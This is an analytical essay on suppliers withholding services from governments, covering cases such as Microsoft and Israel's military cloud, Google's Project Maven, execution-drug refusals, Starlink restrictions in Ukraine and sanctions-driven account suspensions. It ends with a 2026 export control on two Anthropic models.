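Israel had prepared for a cutoff by other suppliers years earlier. In 2021 it awarded Google and Amazon a government-wide cloud contract called Project Nimbus. According to leaked Finance Ministry documents, including a finalised version of the contract, the companies may not restrict how Israel uses their products, even if a use breaches their terms of service. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, a republished investigation by the same three outlets, says Israel wanted these terms because it expected legal challenges over its use of the technology in Gaza and the West Bank.

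Google and Amazon's contract with Israel bars them from suspending or withdrawing service, including to security services and military units, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT*. Under another term, if a foreign court obtains Israeli data from one of the companies and forbids it to tell Israel, the company must send the Israeli government a signal hidden in a payment. Both companies deny evading any legal obligation.

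The bar on suspension is contractual, not technical, so either company could still cut off a military unit's service. When Microsoft did this in September 2025, it could say it was enforcing its terms, but an Amazon executive who wanted to do the same would have to break a contract and explain the resulting lawsuit to shareholders.

If the recordings did go to Amazon, Microsoft's decision helped move a surveillance system from a company that could enforce a rule against it to one that had promised not to enforce such a rule. This is a loss for people who want suppliers to check governments, though not for anyone who cares only about Microsoft's complicity. The loss may be small, since Microsoft had hosted the system for about three years without enforcing its rule.

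Other defence units seem to have moved in the same direction. Globes reported estimates in May 2026 that they had shifted a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google in recent months. Both sides wanted to renew Microsoft's contract at the end of the year, but on a smaller scale and mainly for simple products such as desktop software. Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026) reports that the finance ministry had been pressing agencies to use the Nimbus suppliers since 2021 and that civilian ministries were moving too, so the cutoff was probably not the only cause. But the defence ministry had resisted for years and then moved within months of the dispute, which suggests that Microsoft at least sped up the change.

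Berger, a legal researcher at Stanford, warned soon after the cutoff that security agencies might start to avoid private suppliers, especially foreign ones. So far the Israeli military seems to have gone to other American companies on stricter terms. Berger also argues that technology companies can be a uniquely important check when courts defer to security services that won't restrain themselves. He may be right that no other outsider could have acted, but the military was free to change suppliers.

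### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were filming more video than analysts could watch. Google supplied software that picked out objects in the footage, such as vehicles. After the news site Gizmodo revealed this in March 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to leave the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud division, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019.

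Google finished its Maven contract rather than ending it early, so the Pentagon had nine months to find another supplier. By March 2019 The Intercept was reporting that Anduril, Palmer Luckey's defence company, was working on Maven. Business Insider reported that December that Palantir had taken over Google's work. In 2021 Jack Poulson, a former Google researcher who tracks military contracts, found that Microsoft and Amazon had also received Maven subcontracts, together worth about $50 million.

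Maven grew much larger after Google left. Google's leaders had told employees the contract was worth $9 million, though internal emails included much higher estimates. In 2024 the army gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, and a year later it raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion. American forces used Maven to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria in 2024, and in Iran in 2026.

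Google was among the best companies in the world at image recognition in 2018, so Maven might have improved faster if Google had stayed, though this can't be tested. Any delay was too short to keep Maven out of the wars that followed. The Pentagon had other developers willing to sell, as it did when rivals replaced Anthropic eight years later, and Google's departure left more of the work to companies whose founders thought refusing it was wrong.

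Google's involvement ended only in part. According to an internal email that The Intercept published in 2019, the company taking over would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud service. In June 2018 Google had published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated accepted norms, but it said it would keep working with the military in other areas. It removed both exclusions in February 2025, and five months later it accepted one of the Pentagon's $200 million AI agreements, alongside Anthropic. The employees who signed the letter changed Google's conduct for about seven years, but there is no sign that they changed what the Pentagon did.

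### A boycott from the other direction

Ronnie Barrett's company in Tennessee makes .50-calibre rifles, which armies use to hit vehicles and other targets more than a mile away. In 2002 Los Angeles police displayed one of his rifles at a city council meeting about banning .50-calibre rifles. Barrett wrote to the police chief that he would not sell rifles to people he thought wanted to infringe the Constitution, or repair rifles for them. In 2004 California banned the sale of .50-calibre rifles to most civilians, effective January 2005, and Barrett stopped selling to or servicing any government agency in the state.

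His demand was much clearer than Microsoft's. He thought the ban violated the right to bear arms, and everybody knew he would come back if California repealed it. California kept the ban. Police forces seldom fire such rifles, other companies make them, and a gunsmith can repair one without the factory's help. By the leverage test, the state had very little to lose by refusing. Giving in would have meant reversing a law that its elected legislature had just passed.

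Barrett may not have lost much either, since civilian gun owners admired the boycott and some of them buy rifles. His refusal succeeded if the aim was to avoid complicity, because he no longer armed officials whose policy he considered unconstitutional. Anyone who applauds Microsoft for acting on its principles but thinks Barrett was bullying a state needs a reason other than the effect on the customer. The better reason is that Microsoft withdrew the storage that held the recordings, while Barrett withheld rifles that had no part in passing the law he objected to.

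Barrett may have deterred a few other legislatures, since New Jersey and Illinois did not restrict these rifles until 2022 and 2023. But gun politics explains the long gap at least as well, because legislators considering a ban worry about voters and have little reason to care whether the state police can get a particular rifle repaired.

### Execution drugs

Drug makers had more effect, partly because so many of them refused. In 2010 most American states that executed prisoners used the anaesthetic sodium thiopental, followed by one drug to paralyse the muscles and another to stop the heart. Hospira, the only American company making sodium thiopental, was already running short of it and planned to restart production in Italy. The Italian authorities wanted an assurance that none would be used in executions. Hospira could not give one and dropped the drug in January 2011, so hospitals lost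 it as well.

Governments were restricting supply too. Britain imposed export controls on sodium thiopental in November 2010, and the European Union controlled exports of it and similar anaesthetics from December 2011. Nobody can separate the effect of the companies' withdrawal from that of the export rules, and Hospira withdrew under pressure from a government.

Oklahoma had already found a substitute in pentobarbital, a related drug that vets use to put animals down. In December 2010 it became the first state to execute a prisoner with the drug, and other states followed within months. Lundbeck, the Danish manufacturer, objected and told its distributors in July 2011 to stop selling pentobarbital to prisons that carried out executions. More companies imposed similar controls over the next five years. When Pfizer joined them in May 2016, states could no longer buy an approved execution drug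 openly from any manufacturer.

States tried several ways around drug makers' refusal to supply drugs for lethal injection. Some turned to compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order under lighter federal supervision than manufacturers face. Others used midazolam, a sedative, with poor results. In 2014 Clayton Lockett took 43 minutes to die in Oklahoma, and Joseph Wood took almost two hours in Arizona. Tennessee brought back the electric chair as a fallback that year, and Utah brought back the firing squad in 2015. Alabama carried out the first execution with nitrogen gas in January 2024.

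States also made it harder to find suppliers and press them to refuse. The Death Penalty Information Center, which collects data on executions and is critical of how states carry them out, counted 13 states that passed new secrecy laws between 2011 and 2018. Georgia's law made a supplier's identity a "confidential state secret". Israel used a contract for a similar purpose. In both cases the government kept what it wanted by limiting outsiders' ability to interfere, and the public knew less than before.

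Manufacturers' refusals to supply drugs for executions raised states' costs. Mike Braun, the governor of Indiana, said in 2025 that a dose of pentobarbital cost his state as much as $300,000 and expired after 90 days. Because the drugs expire, a prison has to keep finding willing sellers. A government that uses a hosted AI service also depends on a continuing supplier, while one that already holds the model weights does not.

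### Fewer executions, but not clearly because of the drugs

American executions fell from 46 in 2010 to 20 in 2016 and 11 in 2021. Campaigners could easily take this as a success for the drug companies. But executions had peaked at 98 in 1999, and by 2010 they had already fallen by an average of

(98 − 46) ÷ 11 ≈ 4.7 a year

If that decline had continued at the same rate, the country would have had about 46 − 6 × 4.7 ≈ 18 executions in 2016, slightly fewer than it actually had. A straight line is a crude forecast, and this one reaches zero by 2020. Still, the national figures up to 2016 show no sign that the refusals sped up a decline already under way. Juries had been imposing fewer death sentences since the 1990s, and courts had narrowed who could be executed.

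The number of executions then rose to 47 in 2025, the highest since 2009, while the companies' restrictions were still in place. Florida carried out 19 of them. It had switched to another anaesthetic, etomidate, in 2017, and its governor was signing death warrants at a record rate.

States differed in whether they could continue executions when suppliers withheld the drugs. Texas executed 13 people in 2011, 15 in 2012 and 16 in 2013, the year it turned to compounded pentobarbital. South Carolina executed a man in May 2011 and then nobody for 13 years. Its drugs expired in 2013, and officials said they could not find a seller willing to risk being publicly identified. In May 2023 the state passed a law hiding suppliers' names. It had pentobarbital by September and resumed executions a year later.

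Drug companies were refusing to supply both Texas and South Carolina, so their refusal cannot by itself explain why South Carolina stopped executions and Texas didn't. Texas found a pharmacy to supply the drugs long before South Carolina did. South Carolina's quick purchase after its secrecy law passed is good evidence that the shortage was real, though a lawsuit over the electric chair and the firing squad also prolonged the pause from 2021.

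The lack of drugs probably spared some prisoners from execution altogether. South Carolina had 63 people on death row in early 2011 and about half as many when executions resumed, according to the Associated Press. About 20 had won appeals and received other sentences, and others had died of natural causes. A supplier that only delays a government's actions can therefore prevent some of them if courts or voters act in the meantime. A delay could also prevent some surveillance, since nobody can later record a call that the system missed.

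### When patients were at risk

Missouri planned to execute Allen Nicklasson in October 2013 with propofol, the most widely used anaesthetic in American hospitals. Most of the supply came from Europe. Manufacturers warned that the EU might restrict exports if Missouri went ahead, and doctors feared a national shortage. Governor Jay Nixon called off the execution on 11 October, and the state switched to compounded pentobarbital. It executed another prisoner, Joseph Franklin, 40 days after Nixon's decision, and had executed Nicklasson by mid-December.

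The threat worked because hospitals could not have replaced propofol quickly, while Missouri could use another drug in executions. For the governor, giving in meant a 40-day delay and a change of drug. He would have had to give up far more if the manufacturers had been able to demand an end to executions.

A similar fear lasted longer in Ohio. Governor Mike DeWine said in 2019 that drug companies might stop selling the state medicines for other purposes if it used their drugs in executions against their wishes, which would endanger patients in state programmes. He repeatedly postponed executions, and in 2020 he said lethal injection was impossible in practice. Ohio had last executed someone in July 2018.

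A state that depends on a company for thousands of patients' medicine has a strong reason to listen to it. But the pressure came from a possible loss to people who had nothing to do with executions, and the complicity argument does not justify causing that loss. The companies may never have intended to cause it. DeWine also had his own doubts about capital punishment, and said in 2020 that he had become much more sceptical that it deters crime. A governor who wanted executions could have asked the legislature to allow nitrogen or a firing squad, as other states did.

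## Starlink in the war in Ukraine

Ukraine's army has never had a full replacement for Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. After Russia's invasion in February 2022 destroyed much of the country's communications, Musk sent thousands of terminals, according to Euromaidan Press' *US threatens Ukraine to cut off Starlink* (2025). These portable dishes exchange data with satellites overhead, so they work where cables and phone masts don't. Soldiers first used Starlink to communicate between units. Because it also resists jamming, they later put terminals on drones that attack Russian supply lines or carry supplies to the front, according to The Free Press Journal's *Ukraine Says SpaceX Capped Starlink For Its Military, Disrupting Drone Missions*.

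SpaceX can restrict Starlink service in several ways. Starlink needs a terminal's approximate location to serve it, so SpaceX can refuse connections inside a chosen area (geofencing). It can block individual terminals, because each has its own identifier. It can also disconnect any terminal that moves faster than a set speed, which cuts off some drones but leaves a command post online.

Geofencing works poorly when the front line is moving. If SpaceX blocks service in Russian-held areas to keep Russian troops from using Starlink, Ukrainian troops who advance into those areas also lose service until someone redraws the boundary.

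### The refusal near Crimea

In September 2023 Walter Isaacson, Musk's biographer, published an account of a Ukrainian attempt a year earlier to attack the Russian fleet at Crimea with sea drones. He wrote that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the coast, which would have meant cutting off service during the attack, and that the drones "lost connectivity and washed ashore harmlessly" (quoted in Snopes, 2023).

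Musk replied that the area had never been active and that SpaceX "did not deactivate anything", according to TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout*. Isaacson then corrected his account, saying that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed coverage reached Crimea and that Musk refused to enable it when they found it didn't and asked him to. In a second post, which KTVZ reproduces, Isaacson said he had mistakenly thought Musk made the policy that night: "He now says that the policy had been implemented earlier."

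Isaacson and Musk agree that Ukraine asked for coverage and Musk refused, so this is close to certain. The timing is less certain because Isaacson's correction relies on what Musk told him afterwards. The Washington Post, which had published the extract, worded its own correction differently. According to The Daily Wire, it said Musk "had already disabled" coverage near the coast, whereas Musk says he never enabled it. In either version, the drones had no coverage to lose, so Musk was refusing to extend a service.

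Fortune (2023) reports that Musk said agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war and conflict escalation". Human rights groups that want Microsoft to stop serving the Israeli military also use the word "complicit", but Musk's objection was different. An invading navy's warships are ordinary military targets, and he feared Russian retaliation. He also said that September that US sanctions barred SpaceX from activating Starlink in Crimea without US government permission. If so, he had little choice at the time, though Ukraine could have asked Washington for that permission had it known about the boundary.

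### The bill

In October 2022, CNN revealed that SpaceX was also asking the Pentagon to take over the cost of Starlink in Ukraine (Marquardt, *Musk's SpaceX says it can no longer pay for critical satellite services*). Musk publicly confirmed the dispute, saying that the service had cost SpaceX $80 million and was losing nearly $20 million a month, and that others had paid for only a small percentage of the terminals and service (Fortune, 2022).

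SpaceX's own documents gave a different picture. Governments and other organisations had paid all or part of the price of almost 85% of some 20,000 terminals, and almost 30% of the cost of the connections, reports Babel's *Elon Muskʼs company informed the Pentagon that it can no longer finance*. SpaceX put the service at $4,500 a month for each terminal. The unpaid part would then have been about

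20,000 × $4,500 × 70% = $63 million a month

That is three times the loss Musk claimed, so the $4,500 was probably a list price with a large margin. SpaceX had donated a great deal, but the Pentagon had good reason to question the bill.

Musk gave way the day after his complaint. He wrote "The hell with it" and promised to keep funding the service, according to *Elon Musk retreats from demand for help with funding Starlink in Ukraine* (Barton, 2022). The Pentagon had said that it was talking to SpaceX and looking at other options. A company may reasonably ask somebody to pay for what it has been giving away, but for a day Ukraine's soldiers had to wonder whether they would lose their communications over a funding dispute between Musk and the American government.

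### The reported cutoff around Kherson

In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had told a senior engineer in California to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson in late September 2022, as Ukrainian troops advanced in the south. Reuters cited three people familiar with the order (The Daily Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025)). The engineer, Michael Nicolls, told colleagues, "We have to do this," according to Mediaite's *Elon Musk Killed Starlink Over Ukraine, Hurting a Counteroffensive Against Russia*. Musk reportedly feared that Russia would respond to Ukrainian gains with nuclear weapons.

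Surveillance drones lost their connections and artillery units struggled to aim. A Ukrainian military official said an attempt to surround Russian troops at the town of Beryslav "stalled entirely", according to Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022*. The outage may have let some Russian troops escape or led to Ukrainian deaths, but it did not decide the campaign. Ukraine retook Beryslav and the city of Kherson later that autumn.

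SpaceX called the Reuters report inaccurate without saying which part was wrong. The outages are well supported, because the Financial Times had reported soldiers' complaints about interruptions in early October 2022, nearly three years before Reuters described the order. The claim that Musk ordered them depends on three anonymous sources. The outages could also have an innocent explanation, if troops had advanced past a boundary SpaceX drew to keep Russians off the network. But that would not explain why staff remembered an instruction from Musk, so the report is more likely true than not. If it is true, SpaceX cut off service, and Musk could not use the defence he gave over Crimea, that SpaceX had turned nothing off.

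### What the Pentagon's contract changed

The Pentagon said in June 2023 that it had contracted with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine. That September it awarded a contract for Starshield, the military version, under which it places orders through a Space Force office that buys commercial satellite communications, according to Primary Ignition's *White House Ordered Starshield Limits for Ukraine, Officials Say* (2026). SpaceX no longer had to donate the service, and the Pentagon, which had its own strategy, was now an intermediary between Musk and the Ukrainian troops.

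SpaceX's engineers can probably restrict Starshield's communications service whether or not the Pentagon has asked them to. The service runs over SpaceX's Starlink satellites, according to The Indian Express' *What is Starshield, SpaceX's military version of Starlink?* Britain's version uses the same satellites and ground stations as the public's, with dedicated terminals and separate gateways. The Pentagon owns some Starshield satellites outright, but nothing public suggests that Ukraine's drones depend on those. A contract can give the Pentagon the right to decide, but Primary Ignition's conclusion that this one puts the on/off switch "entirely within the executive branch" is too strong.

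Ukraine also uses the ordinary Starlink service, and Poland pays for those subscriptions. SpaceX sets the terms for that service and, according to Musk, forbids its use for offensive military action. A Ukrainian unit may therefore have one terminal that depends on Polish payments and SpaceX's terms, and another that depends on an American military contract.

The Pentagon faced higher prices from SpaceX in 2026, during the war with Iran. Some customers were paying about $5,000 a terminal for Starlink on military drones, and SpaceX argued that they should have bought the Starshield service at about $25,000. This was a commercial dispute, like Rijkswaterstaat's with Broadcom, and the Pentagon was not protected from it despite having more legal power over SpaceX than any other customer.

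### The minerals talks

On 21 February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Kyiv for a share of Ukraine's mineral wealth. They raised it after President Volodymyr Zelensky turned down an initial proposal, according to three sources cited by Shalal and Roulette in *Exclusive-US could cut Ukraine's access to Starlink internet services over minerals*. TVP World adds that, according to one source, the subject came up again when Keith Kellogg, the American envoy, met Zelensky the day before the report.

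Musk denied the report, according to an update to The Kyiv Independent's *US threatens to shut off Starlink if Ukraine won't sign minerals deal*. He was working for the Trump administration at the time but was not the negotiator, and an official could have made the threat without consulting him. The report is therefore moderately strong evidence that somebody raised a cutoff, but much weaker evidence that the administration had decided to carry one out.

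The United States and Ukraine signed a minerals agreement at the end of April. The threat to cut off Starlink can't explain much of this outcome, because Washington had meanwhile suspended military aid, intelligence and satellite imagery, and the terms had changed. In March Musk wrote that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse" if he turned Starlink off, then promised that he never would. The promise could reassure Kyiv, but his earlier statement described the leverage that comes from controlling the service.

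### A restriction that Ukraine requested

Russian forces were also using Starlink. On 25 January 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, warned that Russia might be guiding attack drones with it. Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister, said such drones fly low, withstand electronic jamming and can be steered from a long distance, according to UNN's *Ukraine launches Starlink "whitelist" in response to Russian use of terminals*.

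At Kyiv's request, SpaceX first stopped terminals in Ukraine from working at speeds above 75 km/h. This temporary measure relied on Russian drones flying faster than Ukrainian ones. The lasting measure was a whitelist of approved terminals, with SpaceX blocking all others. Civilians could register at public service centres from 3 February with an identity document and the terminal's identifiers, according to UNN's *Starlink Whitelist*. Soldiers used a separate secure system. The list was updated once a day at first, so a newly registered terminal could stay offline for up to 48 hours. Fedorov soon announced in *First phase of Starlink's "white list" has been launched* that the Russian terminals had stopped working. Ukraine was still registering terminals at the end of November.

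SpaceX agreed to the whitelist of terminals within 48 hours, according to Ukraine's defence minister. The episode is the best evidence that withholding service selectively can protect a state under attack, and that Musk was willing to do this for Ukraine. But Ukraine still doesn't control the service, because SpaceX can disconnect any terminal that Kyiv adds to the list.

### Ten days in October 2026

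On the night of 13 October, Starshield terminals began losing their connection on fast-moving drones. Ukraine soon identified a limit of 100 miles an hour, or about 160 km/h. Nobody had warned its forces, and several missions failed, as Beskrestnov said in Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026). One corps reported interruptions of 10 to 20 seconds at only 110 to 120 km/h. At 120 km/h a drone covers

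120,000 m ÷ 3,600 s × 20 s ≈ 670 metres

before its operator regains control. The limit also slowed interceptors, which have to catch incoming Russian drones. A Russian Shahed with a propeller flies at roughly 180 km/h, and some newer ones have jet engines.

President Trump was then demanding that Ukraine stop attacking Russian refineries, because he blamed the attacks for high fuel prices before the November midterm elections. The Financial Times had reported an American threat to withhold intelligence and weapons over the same demand. The speed limit could not have stopped the refinery attacks directly, because Starlink doesn't work inside Russia and the drones that hit refineries use other links. If officials meant the limit as pressure, they were trying to stop the attacks by harming something else, as with the threat to Ohio's medicines.

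Almost everybody with power over the service denied responsibility:

- Musk said on 14 October that the US government owned and controlled Starshield, so any limit was up to the military and ultimately the president.
- Two American officials and a Western official told Reuters that Pentagon leaders had received a message from inside the White House that the service needed to be slowed, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*. A senior official replied that the president had never made such a request, and did not say whether anyone else had.
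- The White House also called the disruption a "technical malfunction", according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026).
- On 20 October the Wall Street Journal reported that Musk had ordered the slowdown and had discussed it with Trump beforehand. Reuters could not verify this, The Korea Times' *Musk ordered slowdown of Starlink service used by Ukraine's military, WSJ reports* (2026) notes. People familiar with the matter separately attributed the decision to Musk in CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say*.
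- Hegseth denied that Washington had withdrawn access and suggested that Kyiv had to comply with the terms of service.

The limit may have been a malfunction. Ordinary Starlink had reportedly stopped working above 160 km/h the year before, so mistakenly putting Ukraine's military terminals on the civilian plan would have produced the same limit. But an engineer could have fixed that mistake in hours, and the limit lasted ten days. Hegseth's explanation fits ordinary Starlink better than Starshield, which SpaceX built for military customers.

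The two press accounts could both be true, since someone in the White House could have asked for a slowdown and Musk could have given the instruction at SpaceX. The limit certainly existed and was very probably deliberate, but who decided on it remains unknown.

On 24 October Ukraine's defence ministry said that both services were working at speeds above 400 km/h, according to The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine's drone warfare vulnerability* (2026). In his message, Zelensky thanked members of Congress, the media, the State Department and Trump, and did not mention any concession over refineries. Public criticism may have ended the restriction, but outside observers can't rule out private bargaining.

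### Records that would settle the disputes

Most of the disputed facts should be in files that SpaceX or the US government could produce.

| Disputed point | Useful record |
|---|---|
| When SpaceX blocked the area near Crimea | Dated coverage maps, and any notice sent to Kyiv |
| Whether Musk cut off Kherson | Messages between Musk and Nicolls, and connection logs for September 2022 |
| Whether negotiators threatened a cutoff over minerals | Both governments' notes of the February 2025 meetings |
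| Who imposed the limit in October 2026 | The log of changes to Starshield's settings, and messages between SpaceX, the Pentagon and the White House |

The Kherson logs would be especially informative. If terminals that had not moved lost service at the same moment, somebody switched them off. If only terminals that had advanced lost it, the old boundary was probably the cause. The Republican senator Thom Tillis announced an inquiry for October 2026 into the Pentagon's role and planned to refer the matter to the department's inspector general, who can demand internal documents.

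### One man's discretion

Musk withheld Starlink in Crimea, and reportedly in Kherson, because he feared a nuclear war. His judgement was not unusual, since the Biden administration had similar fears and was refusing to send Ukraine long-range missiles at the time. The record shows little sign that he acted on a whim or for profit. He supplied Starlink early, helped to pay for it and blocked Russian terminals when Ukraine asked.

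The way Musk made these decisions is harder to defend. Ukraine learned of the boundary near Crimea only after it had planned an attack across it, and it could appeal only to him. An army can't plan around a limit that a supplier keeps secret or makes up during a battle. Opponents of a private veto warn of this danger, and Kherson, if Reuters is right, is the clearest wartime example.

The proposed remedy of giving the decision to elected officials did not protect Ukraine. The reported threat over minerals came from officials and, according to Reuters, so did the October 2026 order. Both served American aims unrelated to how Ukraine used the service. Since 2023, Ukraine has needed the goodwill of both Musk and the US president.

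### What else Ukraine and Europe have

Eutelsat, a French company, owns OneWeb, the closest alternative to Starlink. In March 2025 Eutelsat was negotiating with the EU to supply Ukraine and said that it could match Starlink's coverage and latency (the delay before data arrives) in Europe, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025). OneWeb had about 600 satellites at an altitude of 1,200 kilometres, while Starlink had about 7,000, most at around 550 kilometres. The extra height hardly matters for latency, because a signal travelling straight up and back down at the speed of light takes about 8 milliseconds through OneWeb and 4 through Starlink, a difference that a drone operator would not notice.

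The number of satellites and terminals matters much more. A smaller constellation can carry less data, and Ukraine would also need new terminals. In April 2025 Eutelsat had fewer than a thousand terminals in the country, paid for by Germany, while Starlink had tens of thousands. Eutelsat's terminals are enough to keep some headquarters online during a Starlink cutoff, but not to fly the army's drones. The EU plans its own constellation, IRIS², with about 290 satellites, but it will not be ready before about 2030.

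Ukraine's military had backup channels in October 2026 and began deploying them, a defence ministry source said in UA.NEWS's *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense is trying to determine the reason* (2026). Units still cancelled missions. Kyiv has also tried to expand its use of Starlink: Zelensky said his defence ministry had sought American approval and more than $1 billion to use it over Russian territory, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump's Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*. That would have made the refinery attacks depend on Washington's consent, but an army at war may sensibly prefer the best link available now to one in 2030 that nobody can switch off.

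## Cutoffs that follow from another state's orders

The public still doesn't know who ordered the limit on Ukraine's drones, but it is usually clear which state imposed a sanction or export control. That state may never have decided to cut off a particular customer, though. It announces a restriction, and each provider works out which customers it has to drop.

### Suspend first, ask later

A sanctions list names people and companies. When the EU lists a company, it freezes the company's assets in the EU and bans the supply of "economic resources" to it, the broad term that Microsoft had to interpret in Nayara's case. Under an export control, a state requires a licence to supply a particular product to certain people or places.

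Either kind of rule tends to lead to the same sequence:

1. The state adds a name to its list or a product to its controls.
2. The provider's lawyers conclude that a service might now be illegal, and the provider suspends it, often without notice.
3. The provider asks for a licence or a clarification, or rearranges the service so that the rule no longer applies.
4. If that works, the provider restores the service.

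The penalties explain why providers suspend before they ask. An American company that helps a sanctioned person risks a $1 million fine, and the people responsible risk 20 years in prison, according to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*. Suppose a customer pays $500,000 a year and it takes ten days to find out what the law allows. Suspending the account costs the provider

$500,000 × 10 ÷ 365 ≈ $13,700

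in fees. Compared with a $1 million fine, suspension is the cheaper choice once the chance of being fined exceeds about 1.4%. The customer's own losses may be hundreds of times larger than $13,700, but the provider has little reason to count them unless the customer can sue or other customers are watching.

### Nayara Energy

The EU adopted its 18th package of sanctions against Russia on 18 July 2025. The package listed Nayara because Rosneft held a stake in it and its exports of refined products helped Russia earn money from oil. Christakis writes that shippers and insurers backed away and the refinery reportedly cut production. Within days, Microsoft had suspended all of Nayara's Microsoft 365 office software, including Outlook email and Teams messaging.

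Within Microsoft, only the European subsidiaries and staff had to obey the EU's sanctions, but they share code and support work with the rest of the company. Microsoft would have found it hard to be certain that none of them had helped serve Nayara, and suspending the whole account removed that doubt.

Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension and that Microsoft was applying EU law in a country where that law had no force. India's government said that it "does not recognise unilateral sanctions". Microsoft restored the services just before the hearing, so the court no longer had an urgent question to decide. The next Indian customer cut off this way therefore can't cite a ruling on whether a foreign sanctions list excuses a provider from its contract.

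Microsoft said only that it was discussing "service continuity" with the EU. The EU has published neither an order to suspend the services nor a licence to restore them. If the services were legal when Microsoft restored them, they were probably legal when it suspended them, unless the EU gave permission privately or Microsoft took its European staff out of the work. The lawsuit may also have influenced Microsoft's decision, because a judge could have ordered it to resume service, as a Dutch judge had ordered Broadcom a month earlier. The refiner Nayara remained under EU sanctions after Microsoft restored its email.

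### The prosecutor's email

The International Criminal Court in The Hague issued arrest warrants in November 2024 for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister. In February 2025 President Trump responded with sanctions that named the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had blocked Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss email service. heise online's *Criminal Court* reports that his British bank accounts were frozen too.

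Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, denied in June that the company had stopped or suspended services to the court. heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reports that a spokesperson had earlier said Microsoft was in contact with the court "throughout the process that led to excluding the sanctioned official from Microsoft services". Both statements can be accurate, because Smith was referring to the court and the spokesperson to Khan. Neither said whether Microsoft or the court's own administrators closed the account. Techzine adds that Microsoft would not explain what it meant by "disconnection". There is good evidence that Khan lost the account, but Microsoft's exact role remains unclear.

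According to the German magazine WirtschaftsWoche, Microsoft's lawyers later concluded that the company only supplies a technical platform and that customers decide which employees may use it. On that view, Microsoft would not intervene if the same thing happened again. The argument suits both sides, because the court isn't subject to American law and Microsoft could say it never served a sanctioned person directly. But no judge has ruled on it, and an American official could reply that Microsoft still provides the service.

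By December 2025 Washington had sanctioned eleven people at the court: Khan, his two deputies and eight judges. Reuters reported in September that Trump was considering sanctions on the whole institution, which law lecturer Benjamin Thorne thinks would bring the court to a halt. The Dutch government has been talking to the court's suppliers to prevent overcompliance, where suppliers withdraw more than the sanctions require. If suppliers suspend service first because they are unsure what the sanctions require, a host state can help simply by reducing that uncertainty.

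On 31 October 2025 the court confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, an open-source package from ZenDiS, a company that Germany's interior ministry founded in 2022. Because the code is open, the court could keep running OpenDesk even if ZenDiS withdrew, though someone would have to maintain it. The change covers only part of what the prosecutors use. They store evidence with a Boston company and manage it on software from Relativity, a Chicago company that works with Microsoft, under a five-year, $2.5 million contract signed in 2022. The court was still a Microsoft customer in 2026 and has not said how much of the switch is complete.

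So Microsoft lost some of the court's business over one official's account. There is no report that Khan got the account back, but he went on leave for unrelated reasons that May, so his case is weak evidence of whether Microsoft would have restored it.

### Finance, software and satellite images

In April 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, American and British sanctions on Alfa Bank reached its Dutch subsidiary, Amsterdam Trade Bank. The EU had not sanctioned the Dutch bank, but Deutsche Bank, ING and UBS blocked its accounts, and many of its digital suppliers said they could no longer support it. It went bankrupt even though it had enough assets to cover its debts. Nobody can say how much the loss of software contributed, because the bank couldn't use its own money and would probably have failed even with working email. The case does show that some customers can't survive the wait when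 a provider suspends service first and seeks a licence afterwards.

In October 2019 Adobe announced that it would shut off its design and document software throughout Venezuela to comply with an American executive order aimed at the country's government. Adobe could not be sure whom it was still allowed to serve, so users such as photographers and students also stood to lose access. Within weeks the company obtained a licence from Washington and restored service.

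SWIFT, the Belgian network that carries payment messages between banks, suspended some Iranian banks in November 2018. It called the step regrettable but necessary for the stability of the financial system. The EU opposed the American sanctions behind the decision and expressed regret, but Washington could still threaten SWIFT with secondary sanctions, which penalise foreigners for dealing with a sanctioned target. SWIFT's European base therefore did not protect its customers from an American rule, so using a local supplier may not be enough to prevent a cutoff.

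The US government had been buying satellite images from companies such as Maxar and sharing them with Ukraine through an online portal. In March 2025, it suspended the Ukrainian accounts on that portal while also withholding weapons and intelligence. Maxar made no decision, since the US government was the customer and stopped sharing what it had bought. Access returned within about a week, after Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. The US used the cutoff as pressure and got a concession, but losing weapons and intelligence probably mattered more to Ukraine than losing the images, some of which it could buy elsewhere.

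### Why Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June 2026 order against Anthropic's two strongest models was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Under export rules, giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export". An American firm could therefore have broken the rules by letting one French engineer use Fable, either directly or through a program that automatically passed her requests to the model.

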